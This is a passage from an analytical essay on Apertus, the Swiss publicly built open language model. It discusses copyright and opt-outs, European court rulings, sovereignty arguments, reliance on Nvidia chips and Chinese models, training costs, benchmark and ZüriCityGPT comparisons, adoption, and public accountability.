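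This objection is hard for Bosselut to answer because it shows a conflict between two of his claims. Full openness requires republishing the licensed text, which an ordinary licence rarely allows. The team could pay owners to release their text to everybody, but that would probably cost more than an ordinary licence.

Others believe that training on public text needs no permission. Fan and colleagues quote the Library Copyright Alliance, an American group, which holds that using copyrighted works to train a model is generally fair use under US law, and that infringement begins when the output is too similar to a protected work. On this view, the Apertus team gave up useful medical text unnecessarily. Fan and colleagues recommend respecting opt-outs anyway, because they found that a good model is possible without the blocked sites. That reasoning depends on the loss in quality staying small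 as more owners opt out.

European court rulings have partly supported both AI developers and copyright owners. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a German non-profit that had copied one of his pictures while building a free dataset. The court relied on the exception for scientific research, which copyright owners cannot opt out of. Apertus might be treated similarly because it is a university project, although companies may also use it commercially.

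In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about German song lyrics. It held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains copies of them, and that the exception for text and data mining does not cover those copies. Decisions of regional courts do not settle the law for Europe, but if other courts follow Munich, developers will have to prevent memorisation as well as honour opt-outs. The Goldfish objective may work less well on song lyrics, because many websites post the same song with slightly different line breaks, as they do with Keats and Shakespeare.

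## Whether public institutions should build such models

Bosselut gave his most direct answer to who should build the model in October 2026. In Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*, he says that unless Switzerland has something like Apertus, "we have no control over the future of AI in this country". He argues that the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude could cut off Swiss users overnight, or decide to send everything those users type to the US government. He sees the same danger in Chinese models.

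### The case for a public model

In the joint report on version 1.5, Xu and colleagues present "infrastructure built in the open, by public institutions, on documented data" as the alternative to depending on a few providers. They also say that working on such a model gives researchers the expertise to teach the next generation of engineers. SATW says that students gain expertise this way too, and that few students elsewhere get to work on a modern language model during their studies.

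The argument about neglected languages is more clearly Bosselut's own. He tells Herzog that the purpose of Apertus is "democratising AI", and Herzog gives the example of a school in Nigeria that can now develop lessons in a language largely absent from other models. Jaggi puts more weight on data protection. In an interview with the Swiss IT company ti&m, he recommends Apertus to organisations that want to host a model themselves rather than rely on American or Chinese providers.

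Sanders and Schneier make a more political case on the blog Schneier on Security. They blame many of AI's harms on the business strategies of the companies that sell it. They argue that a public developer could use properly licensed data and renewable energy, choose a model size that balances cost against usefulness, and offer the model at cost, like a utility. Above all, they want a counterweight to corporate power, while Bosselut's quoted remarks about companies are much narrower.

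Bosselut's warning about a sudden cut-off is right about services that run on a company's own computers, but it doesn't apply to an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, running on a Swiss server. Alibaba could still stop publishing new weights, which would leave a country that had only adapted other people's models with ageing ones. His argument is strongest if "the future of AI" refers to this risk.

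### What Apertus depends on

Swiss organisations can use the finished Apertus on their own. Building the next version is harder to do alone.

The Alps supercomputer contains nearly 11,000 chips from Nvidia, an American company. In January 2025 the Biden administration narrowed the list of countries that could import the most advanced chips, which was a blow to Swiss AI research, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s uphill climb to AI sovereignty*. The Trump administration said in May that it would drop the rule, but a future government could bring it back when Switzerland needs to replace Alps. Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI Center, told Swissinfo that control over the whole supply chain is "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland". Thomas Schulthess, who heads CSCS and advises the Apertus project, favours moving computing capacity abroad and using local resources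 for pilot projects, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre*.

The training text also comes largely from collections that others prepared. For version 1.5, almost half the text in the first two stages of continued pretraining came from one collection of educational web pages that Hugging Face, an American company, had filtered. Two Nvidia datasets supplied about 22% of the text in the third stage, for which the team chose higher-quality material.

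The project's most awkward dependence is on Chinese models. The team trained version 1.0 to follow the Swiss AI Charter, eleven principles that the team based on Swiss civic traditions. They gave the model questions about controversial issues, used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score how well each answer followed the Charter, and rewarded high-scoring answers.

Version 1.5 uses more outside models. Xu and colleagues converted images into tokens with software from Emu3.5, a Chinese model. They generated reasoning examples with three more Chinese models (Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7) and Google's Gemma-4-31B.

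The Apertus team's dependence on downloaded models is milder than dependence on a ChatGPT subscription, because nobody can withdraw the copies it already has. But the team cannot trace a bias that Apertus picks up from these models, and MeditronFO has the same problem. The Apertus team would also lose some of its tools if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights. A public model therefore protects only partly against the risk that justifies building it.

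### What it cost

François Pilet, a journalist and co-founder of an investigative website, attacked the price of Apertus soon after its launch. He mocked an answer that described Chillon Castle as originally a fortified village in the middle of the lake. He complained that the two federal institutes had spent ten million francs on "a modern art performance" while tripling fees for foreign students.

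Sanders and Schneier give a much higher estimate, 36 to 100 million dollars for computation alone. Schlag told them that the final training run took 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour) and that the total with experiments was perhaps 10 million. They assume a commercial price of 6 to 10 dollars per GPU-hour. The low figure covers only the final run at the lowest price. With the experiments included, the range is 60 to 100 million dollars.

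Both figures can be right, because the team did not rent its computer. Switzerland paid around 100 million francs for Alps, according to Swissinfo. Running all year, its chips could supply about 95 million GPU-hours, so Apertus used roughly a tenth of one year's capacity. If Alps lasts five years, that share of the purchase price is about 2 million francs. According to SATW, electricity for the training run cost over a million more. There were also salaries for about 20 researchers who worked mainly on the project for six months, and for some 80 others who spent less time on it. On these assumptions, ten million francs is a plausible cost to the public, though Pilet doesn't break the figure down. The higher estimate is closer to what a developer without a supercomputer would pay.

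The purchase price also leaves out what other scientists could have done with the machine. The Swiss AI Initiative's grants allow it 10 million GPU-hours a year on Alps, about as much as Apertus used in total. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about this allocation. The team also has to ration its own share, and it trained the larger version 1.5 model on half the intended tokens to free processors for the next project.

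### How well the models perform

The larger Apertus 1.0 model scored 69.6% on MMLU and 78.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description. Sanders and Schneier put these scores about 8% below those of OLMo 2, which has less than half as many parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5, which is no longer new, scored above 92% on MMLU. Sanders and Schneier consider Apertus closer to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022.

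Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Jaggi told ti&m that fully open models trail open-weight ones by a few months, and that open-weight models trail the commercial frontier by a few months more. That gap is much smaller, but Jaggi was describing fully open models in general, and OLMo, another fully open model, was already ahead of Apertus.

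An early independent test of the language skills central to Bosselut's case had mixed results. In *Apertus tested*, Winkler found the model's French excellent and a translation into Romansh successful. But when asked its name in Romansh, the model replied in English that it didn't understand. In Ladin, a related language of the Italian Alps, it kept repeating the same sentences. These were only a few prompts, but they suggest that exposure to a language in pretraining does not guarantee that a model can hold a usable conversation in it.

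Xu and colleagues report that version 1.5 is better on nearly every benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model leads fully open models of its class on knowledge, instruction-following and cultural benchmarks. It also beats every open-weight model in their comparison at instruction following. An optional thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, raises mathematics scores by as much as 20 points. The model is still weaker than other open models at reading text in images.

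The larger model is less impressive for its size. It does little better than the smaller one on images and audio, which Xu and colleagues attribute partly to its shortened training. Ibrahim reports that the original 70-billion-parameter model is still well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Artificialy praises the progress in version 1.5 but finds the model weaker than other open-weight models as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

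Some of the difficulties were organisational. The team discarded its first training run for the smaller version 1.5 model because the learning rate was too high and the scripts had missed the high-quality English web text, mathematics and code. Those files were scattered across personal directories. Automatic clean-up on the Alps cluster later deleted part of the prepared data, which the team had to regenerate. Companies may make similar mistakes without publishing them, but a team with more permanent engineering staff would probably have avoided some of these problems.

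The most useful comparison with a commercial product comes from Liip (2026), a Zurich digital agency. Its search tool ZüriCityGPT answers questions from documents on the city's website, and Liip runs one version on an OpenAI model and another on Apertus. Liip's software scored answers to real users' questions, including for faithfulness, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely an answer keeps to the source documents.

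| Model | Answers scored | Good answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 1,466 | 40.2% | 0.53 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 287 | 59.2% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,935 | 70.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 216 | 86.6% | 0.84 |

Apertus 1.5 improved a lot but still did worse than GPT-4o-mini, the older of the two OpenAI models. The comparison is not quite fair, because Liip gives Apertus half as much source text (16,000 tokens instead of 32,000) and uses a weaker program to find the relevant documents for it. When someone asked who the mayor was, version 1.0 named the previous mayor, while version 1.5 replied that the documents it had received did not contain the name. On 20 identical questions, Apertus 1.5 averaged 4.70 out of 6 and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 5.15, and the two models scored the same on 12 of the questions.

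Liip restricts the source text because Apertus costs about four times as much per token. Apertus is both weaker and more expensive here than Luna, OpenAI's economy option and the smallest model in its family.

### Who uses it

Liip states that the production version of ZüriCityGPT runs on an OpenAI model and that only the parallel open-source version runs on Apertus. Herzog cites ZüriCityGPT as evidence that the Zurich city council uses Apertus, which is wrong about the main service. Jaggi describes the Zurich project as a pilot. Josef Kruckenberg, who heads generative AI projects at Liip, told Ibrahim that the agency had not yet used Apertus in client projects because "we felt it wasn't ready yet".

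Ibrahim reported four million downloads in September 2026, and Swissinfo reported six million at the end of October. These figures are hard to interpret because one user may download a model many times and another may download it but never run it. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions, which are better evidence of use.

Ticino's translation service is the clearest public example of Apertus in use. The EPFL AI Center reports that Bajour, a Basel news outlet, runs Apertus locally to prepare political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court is piloting the model.

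Proton's assistant Lumo could bring Apertus far more users, because it offers the model as an option to tens of millions of people. Anchisi does not report how many choose it, but quotes Proton's director of AI, Eamonn Maguire, as saying that a European AI "needs to be competitive so that people actually use it". This is hard to reconcile with Schlag's position that Apertus is not competing with frontier models. Apertus may not need to beat those models, but Lumo's users can switch to another model whenever they find its answers disappointing.

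### Adapting a model instead of building one

A government could skip pretraining, download a strong open-weight model and spend its money on adapting it. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then based most of version 4 on models from Google and Alibaba. Sanders and Schneier think public agencies face a hard choice here between cost and usefulness. Singapore also has a version based on Apertus, which shows that a country can avoid the expense of pretraining by using another country's public model.

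Public institutions may find it harder to keep up with the field than to build a first model. Alexander Ilic, who heads ETH Zurich's AI Center, told Swissinfo that Switzerland will probably need 20 to 100 times more computing power within ten years. The government has committed about 20 million francs to the Swiss AI Initiative through 2028. Apertus's schedule has already slipped. Schlag hoped to release version 1.5 in the spring of 2026, but it came out in late July. Jaggi told ti&m to expect a new base model towards the end of 2026, but the official roadmap now lists it for 2027.

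The Federal Chancellery, which coordinates the Swiss government's work, is also doubtful. It told Swissinfo that sovereign technology needs continuing money for infrastructure and staff, and that open-source models like Apertus offer no extra stability because volunteers around the world maintain them. The point about volunteers fits Apertus badly, since its core team works at EPFL and ETH Zurich. But the need for continuing money and staff is a real problem. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that maintaining a model for civic use involves many tasks that produce no publications and do not help researchers get tenure.

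Bosselut replies to critics such as Pilet that the team has done most of the work and others can now build on it for free. This is partly convincing, because Liip found that much of Apertus's remaining weakness came from the document search around it, which others can improve without retraining the model. But for version 1.5 the team pretrained the smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens, more than a quarter of the original amount, and it plans regular releases, which the public would have to keep paying for.

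Several researchers would rather have countries share the cost. Joshua Tan of Public AI helped to start an initiative called "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European countries set up together to compete with American industry. Jaggi also calls for more international sharing of computing power. Such a consortium would still be public, but its members would depend on one another, so Switzerland would have less independence than Bosselut suggested when he spoke of controlling AI "in this country".

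### Public money without political control

Sanders and Schneier support Apertus, but they doubt that it is accountable enough to count as a public utility. The public pays for it and civil servants run it, yet its scientists have deliberately kept it largely independent of political institutions, and citizens have less say over it than over electricity and water.

The Apertus team wrote the Swiss AI Charter and then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who on average agreed with 97% of its principles. The sample was small, and people readily agree with principles such as privacy and sustainability. A harder test would be to ask them what the model should do when two principles conflict. The Swiss AI Initiative says it will set up a more democratic process for revising the Charter.

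There is good reason to keep politicians at some distance, because a government that could edit Apertus's Charter might be tempted to protect itself. The Chinese model DeepSeek already refuses to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Public universities combine state funding with academic freedom, but that arrangement suits a research project better than a service that cantons and courts rely on. A government could oversee the budget, the release schedule and support for public users without letting ministers decide what the model may answer.

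### Which uses need a publicly built model

The disagreement is mostly about which uses need a publicly built model and which just need the best model available. Answering questions about Zurich's rubbish collection seems to need only the best available model. Medicine fits Bosselut's preference for specialised AI, but it is not yet a clear case for a publicly built model either, since Google's Gemma 3 did better on the medical tests than the adapted Apertus.

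Confidential work needs a model that runs locally, but not necessarily a public one. Ticino's translation software ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, before it moved to Apertus. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the canton switched partly because it feels obliged to use ethical software. Rudi Belotti, speaking for the canton, says that the training data was not copyright-protected and that its owners had released it for AI training. His claim is too strong, because copyright covers most web text and the Apertus team assumes permission when owners have not objected. Still, the canton wanted to know where the data came from, and Mistral does not disclose that.

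The case for public institutions building models is strongest where users need both documented data and support for a small language. Ai2 has shown with OLMo that developers outside the public sector can document their data. But Ai2 works mainly in English, and companies have little commercial reason to prepare good Romansh text for a few tens of thousands of speakers.

Training specialists is also a good reason for public institutions to build such models, since downloading a finished model does not teach anybody how to run thousands of processors together for months. Building a smaller model might teach much of this for less money, but not how to deal with failures that appear only at full scale.

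Apertus is useful as insurance against losing access to foreign models only for work it could take over from them. According to Artificialy, it could already handle translation between Switzerland's national languages, but not yet agentic tasks.
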